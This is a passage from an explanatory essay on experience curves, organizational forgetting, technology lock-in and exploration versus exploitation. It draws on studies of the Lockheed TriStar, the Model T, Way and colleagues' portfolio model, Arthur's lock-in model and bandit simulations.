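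*The structure of technological learning* (2026) raises the same problem for water electrolysis, which uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Experience curves for energy technologies usually attribute all cost reductions to cumulative deployment, although some come from larger factories, research, or cheaper loans as lenders come to see a technology as less risky. Different components of a system can also get cheaper for different reasons, so a single curve may be a poor guide to how much a builder would learn from one more plant.

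None of this explains why learning should follow Wright's particular curve. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) offers a theory in which experience is the set of situations a learner can already handle. If the work is uniform, the learner soon meets every situation, and errors fall exponentially. If the work includes a long tail of rare situations, there is always something left to learn, and improvement follows a power law like Wright's. Someone who repairs one model of bicycle might see every common fault in a month, while someone who repairs old cars is still finding new ones after twenty years. On this theory, how much experience survives a change of product should depend on how many situations the old and new products share.

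### What a switch gives up

We can use the 80 percent curve above to calculate the cost of switching designs. Suppose a boatyard has built four boats of design A, the first for $1,000, and has orders for four more boats of either A or a new design, B. Four more of A would cost $2,204. If B has the same curve and nothing learned on A helps with it, four of B would cost $3,142. The yard should switch only if customers will pay at least $938 more for the four Bs, or about $235 a boat.

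If the yard had already built eight of design A, the next four would cost only $1,881, and switching would cost an extra $1,261. The yard would have become more committed to A without signing a contract or buying a machine. This source of lock-in need not involve any error, because the money already spent on A is gone either way, but the skill gained still saves money on the next boat.

If half of the yard's experience with A also counts toward B, then after four As the yard starts B as though it had already built two. Four Bs then cost $2,499, and the penalty for switching drops from $938 to $296. Half the experience removes more than two-thirds of the penalty because unit costs fall fastest at the start of the curve.

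These calculations assume that experience lasts forever, but managers noticed long ago that it may not. In *Profit from the learning curve*, Hirschmann (1964) described costs rising mid-contract after a substantial interruption, such as a change of model or a move to new premises.

### Lockheed's TriStar

The best-known evidence on lost experience comes from the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied passenger jet. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, in a volatile market where it competed with a very similar plane, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. Benkard obtained Lockheed's record of the labor hours spent on each plane. Earlier studies had mostly used military aircraft, which factories tend to build at an even pace and with few variants. Lockheed's output ranged from 4 to 42 planes a year and included four models, which made the effects of slowdowns and model changes easier to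 detect.

At first the hours fell much as Wright's law predicts. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had taken. The hours then rose again, reaching a second peak at the 181st plane in 1980. An ordinary experience curve fits the first 112 planes well, with a learning rate of 30 percent, but it fits the whole run badly because under Wright's law more experience can never increase the hours required.

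Benkard's explanation is organizational forgetting, the loss of production experience over time. In this model, the experience available in a given month is

(δ × the previous month's experience) + planes built in the previous month,

where δ is the share that survives each month. Benkard estimated δ at 0.96. That sounds high, but it means that only 61 percent of the experience a firm has in January is still there a year later. Allowing for forgetting removed more than three-quarters of the variation in hours that the ordinary curve had left unexplained. The estimated learning rate also rose to about 36 percent, now measured for each doubling of the experience that the firm still has.

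Lockheed could lose expertise without any worker forgetting anything, because aircraft assembly depends on workers' skill and laid-off workers take theirs with them. A union agreement also let senior workers move into vacant jobs, or displace junior workers during layoffs. One vacancy could set off as many as ten moves, each putting someone in an unfamiliar job.

With forgetting, a plant's experience depends on its pace of production. A plant that builds two planes a month will eventually have experience worth 50 planes, because at that level it loses 4 percent, or two planes' worth, each month. At four planes a month, experience settles at 100 planes' worth. In the long run, the faster plant needs about 36 percent less labor per plane, even if both plants have built the same number of planes in total.

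This favors a short, fast production run over a long, slow one. Benkard estimated that the L-1011 took an average of about 381,500 hours per plane. Building a single model at 20 a year would have taken 373,700, and building it at 40 a year, in half the time, would have taken 324,600. Building the same mix of models that Lockheed did, but at a steady 20 a year, would have raised the average slightly, to 385,100, because planes take fewer hours in a busy year, when the experience of building others is recent. If storing unsold planes costs nothing, the cheapest schedule in Benkard's model is to run at full capacity from start to finish. In some simple experiments, even a modest storage cost made Lockheed's actual schedule look close to the best one.

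Forgetting also makes temporary switches more expensive, because a firm can lose its ability to return to an old product unless it pays to maintain it. Suppose a firm has been building one plane at a steady rate, stops for two years to build something unrelated, and then comes back. At Lockheed's rate of loss, it would have about 38 percent of its old experience left, and the first plane after its return would take about 85 percent more labor than the last one before the break. Forgetting reduces what a firm gives up by leaving for good, however, because some of its experience would have faded anyway. It also limits how far a long-established producer can pull ahead of a newer one.

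### A new model on the same line

The L-1011 data also show how narrowly experience can apply. Three of the four models shared a fuselage and differed mainly in accessories. The fourth, the L-1011-500, had a shorter fuselage with two fewer doors and a different cargo layout. Lockheed introduced it in 1978 and built it in the same plants on the same production line.

Benkard estimated that about 70 percent of the experience gained on either version carried over to the other. The first L-1011-500 therefore took about 25 percent more labor than another plane of the old type would have. If the firm built both versions in equal numbers, each would keep needing about 11 percent more labor than a single model, because each plane would add less to the experience available for the other version. The transfer estimate was the least stable in the study, ranging from 70 to 79 percent as Benkard changed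 the other variables. Transfer between unrelated aircraft is presumably lower.

Jordan and Graves's model of a chain of car plants leaves out this cost of variety. If building a second car reduces what workers learn about the first, each added link has an ongoing cost even when changeovers are free.

### Strikes and missing parts

Lockheed's costs might have risen for reasons other than forgetting. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) argue in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* that Benkard's estimate of forgetting is too large because it leaves out ordinary disruptions on the factory floor. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, where they analyzed the costs of another passenger jet, the MD-80.

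Kleiner and colleagues began with strikes, which stop workers from practicing while supervisors and managers carry on. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, reports that they found costs on both the MD-80 and L-1011 lines rose slightly just before and after a strike, then quickly returned to normal. They take the small increase as a sign that individual workers lose some skill, and think the organization as a whole forgets little.

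Benkard's estimates imply that if a plant with steady output completes nothing for three months, it keeps 88 percent of its experience and needs about 8 percent more labor when it restarts. So the forgetting model also predicts a small rise. The quick recovery is harder to reconcile with the model, which predicts that the lost experience comes back slowly, with about half the shortfall remaining after seventeen months.

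But a strike tests only part of the theory. Benkard's explanation relies heavily on turnover, and strikers usually go back to their old jobs, while laid-off workers may never return. The Lockheed strike also came at the end of 1977, when the plant was building very few planes anyway.

The second part of the critique is more damaging. Kleiner and colleagues built a cost model that includes strikes, parts shortages and the number of aircraft grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline with a broken plane may insist that the manufacturer take the part it needs from an unfinished plane, and the workers building that plane then have to wait or work around the missing part. The model closely tracked the MD-80's costs, including a rise while output was increasing, without assuming large-scale forgetting. Lockheed's costs had also peaked while its output was rising. Benkard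 found that neither the strike nor the difficulty of speeding up production explained the rise in Lockheed's costs, but had no measure of missing parts.

Kleiner and colleagues had no direct record of parts shortages at Lockheed either and used a substitute measure, so their case is stronger for the MD-80 than for the L-1011. They conclude that forgetting is real but smaller than earlier work suggested. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, also found sizable forgetting at ambulance companies, using a method that separates the loss of staff from the fading of skills. The forgetting rate of 4 percent a month at Lockheed is probably a high estimate, since some of it may reflect time spent waiting for parts.

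### Five generations of one product

*Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) found no forgetting in a very different factory. It belonged to an American maker of high-technology hardware components and had moved to a developing country. The study drew on about ten years of weekly records, interviews with managers and time spent on the production floor. The factory made five generations of its main product, fourteen other types of product in smaller volumes, and thousands of custom versions for individual buyers.

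Each doubling of cumulative output allowed the factory to make about 22 percent more with the same labor. The estimated share of experience retained from one week to the next was 1.001, with a standard error of 0.002. Forgetting at Lockheed's monthly rate would give a weekly share of about 0.991, which is hard to reconcile with this estimate. The estimate is still compatible with a loss of up to about 14 percent a year.

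Forgetting may also have been hard to detect at the factory. Its weekly output grew more than sixteenfold, so at any time most of its experience was recent. If output grows at a constant rate, experience can grow at the same pace whether or not a firm forgets, so a lower learning rate in a firm that remembers everything will look much like forgetting in one that doesn't. Lockheed's erratic output makes the two easier to tell apart. It is also plausible that the component factory really did forget less than Lockheed, because its engineers turned what they had learned into better testing equipment and procedures, which stay behind when a worker leaves.

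The findings on variety depend on the kind of variety. Egelman and colleagues measured the overlap between product generations with an index that is 0 when the factory makes only one generation and 0.75 when it makes four in equal amounts. The index rose from 0 to about 0.75 over the period, and they associate this rise with a 43 percent increase in output from the same labor. Part of the reason is that each new generation benefited from experience with the older ones, mainly during its first year. The estimates are consistent with the factory applying everything it had learned on older generations to the new one during that year.

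The factory produced less for a given amount of labor when custom versions made up a larger share of its output, though the paper's calculations of the size of this effect are inconsistent. The researchers also found no significant transfer of learning between the main product and the fourteen others, some of which were several times its size.

All this evidence comes from one factory, where much else rose along with the overlap index through most of the period. Egelman and colleagues added a time trend to their models to account for other gradual improvements, and it made little difference. They also used the timing of customers' orders to check whether managers had chosen the product mix to suit good or bad weeks, and got similar results.

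The factory was committed to a family of products but still changed the product every year or so, because its experience carried over from one generation to the next. Lockheed lost 30 percent of the relevant experience when it made a comparatively small change to the fuselage. Transferring experience makes switching cheaper, but a firm can count on it only when the new product uses much of what the firm learned from making the old one. A firm that expects its market to move in small steps can therefore specialize more safely than one that expects a jump to something unfamiliar.

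### Ford's Model T

Henry Ford's Model T shows both how far a company can move down the experience curve by making a single product and how costly changing that product can be. Ford introduced the car in October 1908 and began mass production in 1913 and 1914. Invention & Technology's *Unplanned Obsolescence* reports that the price of the two-seat runabout fell from $825 at the start to $260 in 1927. American consumer prices nearly doubled over those years, so the fall was more than 80 percent in constant dollars. By 1927, Ford had built over 15 million Model Ts.

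William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne made the car their main example in a 1974 *Harvard Business Review* article on the limits of the learning curve. They describe its price as following an 85 percent curve, falling 15 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. At that rate, a fall of more than 80 percent takes about eleven doublings, roughly the number needed to get from 7,000 cars to 15 million.

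The curve reflects everything that lowered the price, including learning, the new process of the moving assembly line, and economies of scale from Ford's enormous volume. The battery study gives reason not to credit all 15 percent to experience. But most of these savings depended on making one design in great numbers, so they should be counted together when deciding whether to commit.

Cutting costs also shaped the Model T. For some years from 1914 it came only in black, because no other finish dried fast enough for the assembly line. Almost all other American cars had electric starting, ignition and lighting by 1916, but an electric starter did not become standard on the Model T until 1926. The car's transmission and brakes were obsolete or nearly so when it first appeared, and mass production made fundamental changes to them extremely difficult. Ford kept making small changes, mostly to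 speed up production or cut costs. Into the 1920s, the car led the low end of the market only because of its price.

Ford stopped making the Model T in May 1927. According to AcaWiki's *Limits of the learning curve*, a summary of Abernathy and Wayne's article, Ford had fitted its factories so closely to the Model T that retooling them for its successor, the Model A, took a year. Abernathy and Wayne conclude that a firm which single-mindedly pursues lower costs becomes less able to innovate or to respond to competitors' innovations. Abernathy later called this the productivity dilemma.

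Specializing may still have paid off for Ford. Every $100 million that the changeover cost, in new tools, idle plants and lost sales, comes to less than $7 for each Model T sold. If specialization saved even $30 on the average car, it would have paid for a changeover costing $450 million. The savings also came years before the changeover, which makes them worth more. Nobody can say exactly how much of the fall in price a more flexible Ford would have missed, but the runabout's price fell by $565, so $30 looks like a cautious guess.

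This reckoning relies on hindsight, since Ford could not have known in 1913 that the design would sell for so long. It also combines two separate decisions, specializing in 1913 and waiting until 1927 to replace the car. Specializing was probably right, but waiting is much harder to defend, because by the 1920s sales were faltering and competitors' cars were visibly more advanced. Ford could have kept building the Model T while a separate group prepared its successor, much as NUMMI's pilot teams did decades later. That would have cost money every year, but it might have shortened the shutdown.

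In 1906, while orders were pouring in for the Model N, Ford was already planning the Model T to replace it. His plants were less specialized then, which made changing products easier. He was also less attached to the Model N than he later became to the Model T. By 1913 he was calling the Model T "the acme of motor car perfection," and he held that view until the late 1920s. His specialized factories made changing the Model T expensive, but they didn't force him to delay preparing for the change.

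## Concentrate or diversify when investment brings improvement

A government that wants cheap clean power, or a firm choosing between two kinds of battery, has to decide at the start how many technologies to back. Spending on a technology makes it cheaper, as Wright's law predicts, which is a reason to concentrate. But nobody knows in advance how far each technology's cost will fall, so there is also reason to hedge.

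Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, built a simple model of this choice with clean energy in mind. Two technologies can meet a fixed demand of *K* units in any mix. Each has a starting cost *c* and some experience *z*, measured in units already produced. If the decision-maker orders *q* more units of a technology, each of them costs

c × (z / (z + q))^α × e^η,

where α is the exponent in Wright's law and η is a random shock, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The shocks to the two technologies are independent. The decision-maker chooses the mix that gives the lowest value of

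expected total cost + λ × variance of total cost,

where λ measures aversion to risk. At λ = 0 only the average matters. At λ = 0.1 the decision-maker would accept 0.1 more in expected cost to remove one unit of variance.

### Two identical technologies

The main example in the paper uses two almost identical technologies, but treating them as identical simplifies the arithmetic. Suppose each starts with a unit cost of 2 and an experience of 1, α is 0.5, and demand is 2 units. Without shocks, ordering both units from one technology triples its experience, which lowers the unit cost to 2/√3, or 1.15, for a total of 2.31. Ordering one unit from each only doubles the experience of each, so the unit cost is 2/√2, or 1.41, and the total is 2.83, which is 22 percent higher.

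With σ set to 1, a shock of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the cost by about 2.7. Each technology's expected bill is then e^(σ²/2) = 1.65 times its shock-free bill, because multiplying a cost by 2.7 adds more than dividing it by 2.7 takes away. The variance is e^(σ²) × (e^(σ²) − 1) = 4.67 times the square of the shock-free bill.

Concentrating therefore has an expected cost of 1.65 × 2.31, or 3.81, and a variance of 4.67 × 2.31², or 24.9. The even split has an expected cost of 1.65 × 2.83, or 4.66, and a variance of 4.67 × (1.41² + 1.41²), or 18.7. Splitting raises the expected cost by 0.86 and lowers the variance by 6.2, so the two plans tie when λ is 0.86/6.2, or about 0.14.

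The table adds a third plan, which orders 84 percent from one technology and 16 percent from the other. The last three columns give expected cost plus λ times variance, so lower is better.

| Plan | Expected cost | Variance | λ = 0.10 | λ = 0.14 | λ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from one | 3.81 | 24.9 | 6.30 | 7.30 | 8.79 |
| 84/16 | 4.30 | 21.1 | 6.41 | 7.26 | 8.53 |
| Even split | 4.66 | 18.7 | 6.53 | 7.28 | 8.40 |

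At λ = 0.14, the uneven mix beats both full concentration and the even split. Full concentration is best only when λ is below about 0.12, and the even split only when λ is above about 0.16. Between those values, two uneven splits tie for best (84/16 and 16/84 at λ = 0.14), and every split between them is worse.

These thresholds depend on the size of the shocks. If σ were 0.1, so that a typical shock moved the cost by about 10 percent, λ would have to reach about 39 before an even split matched full concentration. The model also assumes that every unit costs what it would after the whole order had been produced. If each unit instead cost what Wright's law gives when it was made, the bills without shocks would be 2.93 for concentrating and 3.31 for splitting. Concentrating would then save 12 percent instead of 18, which is still substantial.

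### Why a financial portfolio has one best mix

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz posed a very similar problem for investors, that of choosing the mix of assets with the best expected return after a penalty for variance. The important difference is that buying a company's shares does not make the company better at its business. If two assets are identical and independent, every mix has the same expected return and the even split has the lowest variance. An investor with any aversion to risk should therefore split evenly, and the portfolio gets worse the further it moves from that split.

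Removing learning from the technology example (by setting α to 0) gives the same answer. Both plans then have an expected cost of 6.59, and splitting halves the variance from 74.7 to 37.4. With learning, splitting raises the expected cost and cuts the variance by only a quarter, because shocks are proportional to cost and splitting leaves both technologies more expensive.

Way and colleagues show the difference algebraically. Without learning, the quantity to minimize is a quadratic function of the mix, so its graph has a single lowest point. The first correction for learning adds a cubic term, which allows the graph to have two separate dips. A small change in an asset's prospects moves the best financial portfolio slightly, but with technologies a small change can alter which dip is lower and so shift the best plan to a very different mix.

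### Jumps between opposite plans

Way and colleagues find three regimes. In the first, one technology is so much better than the others, or the decision-maker cares so little about risk, that the best plan is to put all the investment into one technology. In the second, the best plan is a balanced mix, as in finance. In the third, two very different plans are about equally good, and the best choice switches abruptly between them.

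One of their examples shows such a jump. Technology A is the one described above. B gets cheaper faster, with an α of 0.65, but has slightly larger shocks, with a σ of 1.1. Ordering everything from B has an expected cost of 3.59 and a variance of 30.3, against 3.81 and 24.9 for A. A decision-maker should order only B if λ is below 0.041, and only A if λ is slightly above it. So extra caution at first leads to a different specialization rather than to hedging.

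At this point the two specialized plans score equally, and an even split scores about 15 percent worse than either, so being unsure which technology to back is a poor reason to back both. This changes when the decision-maker is more averse to risk. At λ = 0.25, the best plan gives one technology about 80 percent of the order and the other 20, and the two swap shares when B's α is about 0.71. Way and colleagues point out that someone who has measured α as 0.7, give or take 0.02, can't tell which technology should get the 80 percent. That margin corresponds to learning rates between 37.6 and 39.3 percent, a much narrower range than that of Barwick and colleagues' battery estimates.

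A small error in α can lead to the opposite plan but does little harm, because two plans on either side of a jump have nearly the same value. By the same formula, even the compromise between them scores less than 1 percent worse at λ = 0.25. Larger losses come from badly wrong estimates or from compromising when λ is low.

### Demand, maturity and discounting

The gain from concentrating depends on how much learning is left, which depends on future demand relative to past production. If each of the two identical technologies had already produced 100 units instead of 1, two more units would hardly affect their costs, and without shocks, concentrating would save 0.5 percent instead of 18 percent. With σ at 1, the even split would match concentrating at a λ below 0.001. Mature technologies behave like financial assets, so hedging between them adds little expense.

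A larger market has the opposite effect. In the example where B gets cheaper faster but is riskier, Way and colleagues hold λ at 0.25 and vary demand. The best plan gives most of the order to A when demand is between about 1 and 4 units. Above that, it switches suddenly to B, because a larger order makes B's faster improvement worth the extra risk.

They also consider an established technology competing with a new one. The established technology costs 1, has produced 100 units and has an α of 0.15. The new one costs 2, has produced 1 unit and has an α of 0.2. Both have a σ of 0.1. The new technology gets no orders until demand is at least 20 units, even if the decision-maker is very averse to risk. A decision-maker who ignores risk should wait until demand is about 40 units and then order only the new technology. Risk aversion favors the new technology because it makes relying entirely on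 the established one less attractive.

Discounting works against young technologies because their higher costs come first and the savings later. In a two-period version of the model with a demand of 30 units in each period, using only the young technology costs about 1.4 more than the established one in the first period and saves about 1.6 in the second. Way and colleagues suggest treating each period as 30 to 40 years. Then a decision-maker who ignores risk should choose the young technology only if the discount rate is below about half a percent a year. Most firms use commercial rates high enough to rule it out.

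In this version, the decision-maker fixes both periods' orders at the start and so can't respond to the first period's costs. Way and colleagues acknowledge that solving the problem again later might give a different answer, but note that adjusting a technology portfolio may be so expensive that the decision-maker has to keep the early choices anyway.

### Shared shocks and shared experience

The case for hedging relies on independent shocks. If a rise in the price of steel hits both technologies, they tend to do badly together, and splitting investment between them gives less protection. Way and colleagues find that correlation makes the best plan more specialized. For two identical technologies, above a correlation of about 0.45, the even split has both a higher expected cost and a higher variance than concentrating, so no degree of risk aversion justifies it. Correlated demand reduced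 the benefit of the chain of car plants for a similar reason.

Hedging costs less when experience with one technology also counts toward the other. In the model, producing one technology gives no experience with the other. If every unit of A counted as half a unit of experience for B, and vice versa, the shock-free cost of the even split would fall from 2.83 to 2.53, compared with 2.31 for concentrating. If experience carried over in full, the two plans would cost the same.

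Water electrolysis shows how hard it can be to decide which case applies. *The structure of technological learning* compares its two main commercial types, alkaline and proton exchange membrane (PEM). PEM stacks, the cores of the machines, need platinum, iridium and precise coating techniques that alkaline production does not use. Orders for alkaline stacks would therefore probably do little to make PEM stacks cheaper, which favors concentrating. But supporting equipment and construction account for most of a project's cost, and the study treats experience with those as shared between the two types. A builder who buys some of each might lose much less learning than a comparison of stacks alone suggests. Trade barriers could split experience further by putting Western and Chinese makers of the same type on separate learning curves.

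Another assumption is that the technologies are perfect substitutes. Solar panels and wind turbines both produce electricity, but a grid that relied on solar alone would need a lot of storage for the night, so grids have reasons to diversify that the model omits. In other cases the omitted reasons favor concentration. For example, a firm can't usefully run half its offices on one software system and half on another.

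Real energy systems also have more than two options. Way's *Portfolio analysis for planning a sustainable energy future* describes a version of the problem that includes all the main ways of generating electricity, plus storage, over periods of up to 100 years. This version is too large to solve fully and has many local optima, so researchers can only explore parts of it through what Way calls "sensible guesswork". A planner who starts from today's mix and makes small improvements could easily stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

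### How a market locks in

So far, one decision-maker has chosen for everyone. In most markets, many buyers choose separately, and each improves a technology for later buyers. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modeled such a market with two technologies, A and B, that are open to everyone. Half the buyers are type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are type S, who prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Each buyer chooses once, when their old machine wears out, and takes whichever technology is worth more to them then.

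In an invented example, R-buyers initially value A at 10 and B at 7, S-buyers value A at 8 and B at 10, and each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. At first R-buyers choose A and S-buyers choose B. But once B leads by more than 30 adoptions, R-buyers choose it too, and once A leads by more than 20, S-buyers choose A. Each new buyer is equally likely to be of either type, so at first the lead shifts by one toward A or B with equal probability. Eventually it crosses one of these limits, and from then on everyone picks the leader.

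A has about a 30/(30 + 20), or 60 percent, chance of taking the market, based on the mathematics of random walks. An observer who knows everything except the order in which buyers arrive can calculate this chance but can't predict the winner. If adoption made the technologies less valuable, for example by using up the best dam sites, buyers would turn to whichever was behind, and the two would end up with equal shares whatever the early order.

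Lock-in occurs when buyers stay with an option because past investment has made it more attractive, even if another would have been better. The worse technology can win even when all buyers are alike and nobody makes a mistake. Suppose everyone values A at 10 plus 0.1 for each past adoption, and B at 8 plus 0.3. The first buyer picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 30 adoptions, A is worth 13 to the next buyer. B would have been worth 17 with the same history, but nobody has bought it, so it is still worth 8. With more than 21 buyers, the group would have gained more in total if everyone had chosen B. But no single buyer had a reason to choose B first, and a subsidy would have changed that only if it were large enough to close the gap, which grows with each adoption of A.

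In Arthur's model, both technologies can survive if the benefits of further adoption level off, so lock-in isn't inevitable. But people may adopt a technology simply because they expect others to. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) reports that even rational expectations about later buyers can strengthen the tendency to lock in.

Historical cases are harder to establish. Arthur's 1983 paper suggests that gasoline cars gained a small lead over steam cars between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline designs were temporarily better, and that steam might have been preferable with equal development. The evidence includes a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam car could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. That makes the claim plausible, but a design study from seventy years later can't show what steam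 engineers would have achieved in the meantime.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis ask the stricter question of whether markets stay with the wrong product even when people could readily recognize and correct the mistake. Lock-in in Arthur's sense doesn't require such a mistake. Once A has 30 adoptions, the next buyer is right to choose it, much as the boatyard that has built eight boats of one design may be right to build a ninth. Whether anyone should pay to start again with B depends on how many buyers are still to come.

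### An optimal experimenter can still choose badly

A planner could invest when nobody wants to go first, but would need to know which technology deserves the investment. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), a review of energy models, finds that the uncertainty in a learning rate is often as large as the rate itself. Way and colleagues treat learning rates as known and only the shocks as uncertain.

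Unknown learning rates do not by themselves favor an even split. Suppose the two technologies are identical as before, without shocks, except that each has an α of either 0.3 or 0.7. Committing to one costs 1.85 if its cost falls quickly and 2.88 if it falls slowly. Splitting the order between a fast one and a slow one costs 2.86, hardly less than committing to the slow one. The better reason to try both is to find out which one's cost falls faster and then concentrate on it, which requires a chance to choose again.

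In *Tortoises and Hares*, Cowan (1991) models a central planner who chooses repeatedly between technologies of unknown merit. *Backing the Wrong Horse*, a thesis with a similar model, adds the assumption that each technology improves with use. Cowan shows that central control can raise the expected value of the whole sequence of choices, but one technology still takes over, and it may not be the best.

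A small example, not Cowan's, shows why. A planner uses technology A and is considering B, which is equally likely to be better or worse. Switching permanently would gain 40 if B is better and lose 40 if it is worse. A trial of B costs 5 and succeeds 70 percent of the time if B is better and 20 percent of the time if it is worse. After a success, the chance that B is better rises to 78 percent, and switching is worth about 22. The trial has a 45 percent chance of success, so it is worth 10, which is more than it costs, and the planner should run it.

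After a failure, the chance that B is better drops to 27 percent. Another trial would be worth only about 2.5, even counting the option of more trials, so the planner should give up on B. If B is better, the planner still gives up on it this way 30 percent of the time. This is not an error, given what the trials cost, but the planner will never learn that B was better because B gets no more trials. In Cowan's setting, A also keeps improving with use, which makes a return to B even less likely.

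### Backing one technology at a time

*Innovation Bandits* (Baumgärtner, Köhler-Schindler and Pless, 2025) combines Cowan's repeated choices with the noisy experience curves of Way and colleagues. It gives each technology a score, called a Gittins index, which measures the value of backing that technology with the right to stop at any time. The investor backs the technology with the highest score, watches its cost, and switches if its score falls below another's.

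This investor is highly specialized, almost never backing two technologies at once, but makes very little commitment to any of them. Other things being equal, they prefer volatile costs, because they can keep a technology whose cost falls sharply and drop one whose cost does not. The cautious decision-maker in the earlier model, who had to stick to the plan, had the opposite preference.

Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, models the choice between electric and gasoline drivetrains for American cars. An electric drivetrain cost about $10,000 in 2023 and a gasoline one about $2,500, but battery costs had been falling by about 25 percent with each doubling of cumulative sales. At a discount rate of 1 percent, an investor who compares only expected costs always buys gasoline cars. An investor who can switch starts with electric cars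 and, in about 40 percent of simulations, has moved to gasoline by year 140. On average, the switching strategy costs about 7 percent less than always buying gasoline cars.

Baumgärtner also estimates that a government that began supporting electric cars in 2006 should have expected to continue until about 2035 before the switching investor would choose them without support, with a standard deviation of more than 13 years. An investor following the expected-cost rule would have needed support until about 2049 on average, with a 37 percent chance of still needing it after 2060. Battery costs actually fell faster than the curve predicted, and by 2021 the switching investor would have chosen electric cars without support.

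These results depend on generous assumptions, which Baumgärtner states clearly: switching is free, feedback is immediate, learning rates are known, and the two kinds of car are perfect substitutes. The comparison also omits fuel and other running costs. Free switching is the hardest to accept for a carmaker, as Ford's long shutdown after the Model T suggests. Fast feedback is more realistic for solar farms, which builders can finish within months, than for nuclear plants, which can take over a decade.

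The choice of electric cars could also easily change with the assumed discount rate or learning rate. With discount rates above 2 percent, electric cars would still need policy support, and a car company using a rate of 10 percent or more would start with gasoline under either rule. The 25 percent learning rate assumes that cumulative sales caused the whole fall in battery costs, including the part that Barwick and colleagues attribute to industry-wide progress. To the extent that this progress would happen regardless of what Americans bought, American buyers would gain less by committing early and more by waiting for cheaper batteries.

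## Exploration and exploitation when payoffs keep changing

A failed trial could mislead the planner who tested technology B, but B's merit never changed. In most businesses, an option's merit does change, so what people learn from a trial eventually stops being true. A restaurant's best-selling dish loses its appeal when tastes change, and a dish that flopped three years ago might now do well.

Studies of this problem distinguish exploitation, using and refining the alternative that now looks best, from exploration, trying other alternatives to learn about them. Turbulence is how often and how unpredictably payoffs change. In simulations, the best response to more turbulence is often less exploration, although more exploration seems the obvious response.

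### March's argument

March (1991) argued in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* that organizations that learn from their own results tend to explore too little. Refining a familiar product brings fairly certain, quick returns to the people who did the work, whereas the returns from exploration are uncertain, take longer to arrive and often go to another part of the organization. An organization that does more of whatever has recently paid off will therefore explore less and less.

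Practice strengthens this tendency, just as the boatyard grew more committed to design A with each boat it built. March warns that an organization can become so skilled at an inferior activity that it never gains much experience with a better one.

March also built a model in which an organization tries to learn the answers to thirty yes-or-no questions about the world. Its fifty members start with random opinions, or none, on each question. The organization also has a code, its official procedures and received wisdom, which starts out blank. Members gradually adopt the code's answers, while the code moves toward the majority view of the members whose answers are currently more accurate than its own. Nobody observes the world directly. Eventually the members and the code agree on every question, even where they are wrong, and learning stops. The code ends up more accurate if members adopt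 it slowly, because it can be improved only by members who disagree with it.

March then gave each correct answer a 2 percent chance of flipping each period. The code became more accurate for a while, but as members came to agree, it stopped keeping up with the changes, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Replacing about 10 percent of the members each period prevented this. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some disagreed with the code and were right.

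March wrote that change "makes adaptation essential, but it also makes learning from experience difficult". Posen and Levinthal observe that later writing on strategy has mostly been less careful than March, and that managers often conclude simply that they should adapt more when the world changes more. Their simulation examines the difficulty of learning from experience when the world is changing.

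### Ten alternatives with hidden payoffs

The simulation uses a multi-armed bandit, a model of a gambler at a slot machine with several arms. Each arm has different odds, which the gambler can learn only by playing. In Posen and Levinthal's version, an organization chooses among ten alternatives in each of 500 periods. Every alternative has a hidden probability of success, which the simulation draws from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22. A success earns 1 and a failure loses 1.

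The organization has a belief about each alternative's chance of success. All ten beliefs start at 0.5. After that, its belief about an alternative is the average result of every try so far. It then chooses alternative *i* with a probability proportional to

exp(10 · qᵢ / τ),

where qᵢ is its belief about that alternative and τ (tau) is its exploration setting. A low τ makes it choose almost entirely by its beliefs, and a high τ makes it choose almost at random. Posen and Levinthal give the example of three alternatives that an organization rates at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7. The formula gives these chances:

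| Exploration setting τ | Chance of choosing the one rated 0.8 | Chance of choosing each one rated 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 11% |
| 1 | 58% | 21% |
| Very high | 33% | 33% |

Posen and Levinthal simulated 25,000 organizations, each with its own set of hidden payoffs, and divided them equally among five values of τ from near 0 to 1. They began with a stable world, in which payoffs never change. Organizations with τ at 0.5 did best, earning an average of 280 points, which means 78 percent of their choices succeeded. Random choices would succeed 50 percent of the time, and an organization that knew the best of its ten alternatives from the start would succeed about 83 percent of the time.

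Organizations that hardly explored often settled on the first alternative that did reasonably well, and by the end only 39 percent of them were using the best one. Organizations with τ at 1 had the most accurate beliefs, but they switched alternatives about every second period and so made little use of what they knew. Posen and Levinthal fitted a curve through the five results and estimated that the best τ in a stable world is 0.56.

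### Rare and frequent shocks

Posen and Levinthal then added shocks. Each period has a fixed probability of a shock, which they varied from 0.5 to 32 percent. A shock redraws each alternative's payoff with probability one half, so a payoff lasts 200 periods on average when the chance of a shock is 1 percent, 25 periods when it is 8 percent, and about 6 when it is 32 percent.

The best amount of exploration rose at first as shocks became more frequent, then fell over most of the range. So an organization that faces frequent change should explore less than one that faces occasional change.

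The paper is inconsistent about where the turning point lies. Posen and Levinthal describe exploration as increasingly useful up to a shock probability of 2 percent when they compare their results with March's. But in explaining the mechanism, they say the best level of exploration rises until the shock probability reaches 1 percent, then falls between 1 and 2 percent. The peak is uncertain anyway, because they tested only a few shock probabilities (0.5, 1, 2, 4 percent and so on) and estimated the best τ for each from five settings.

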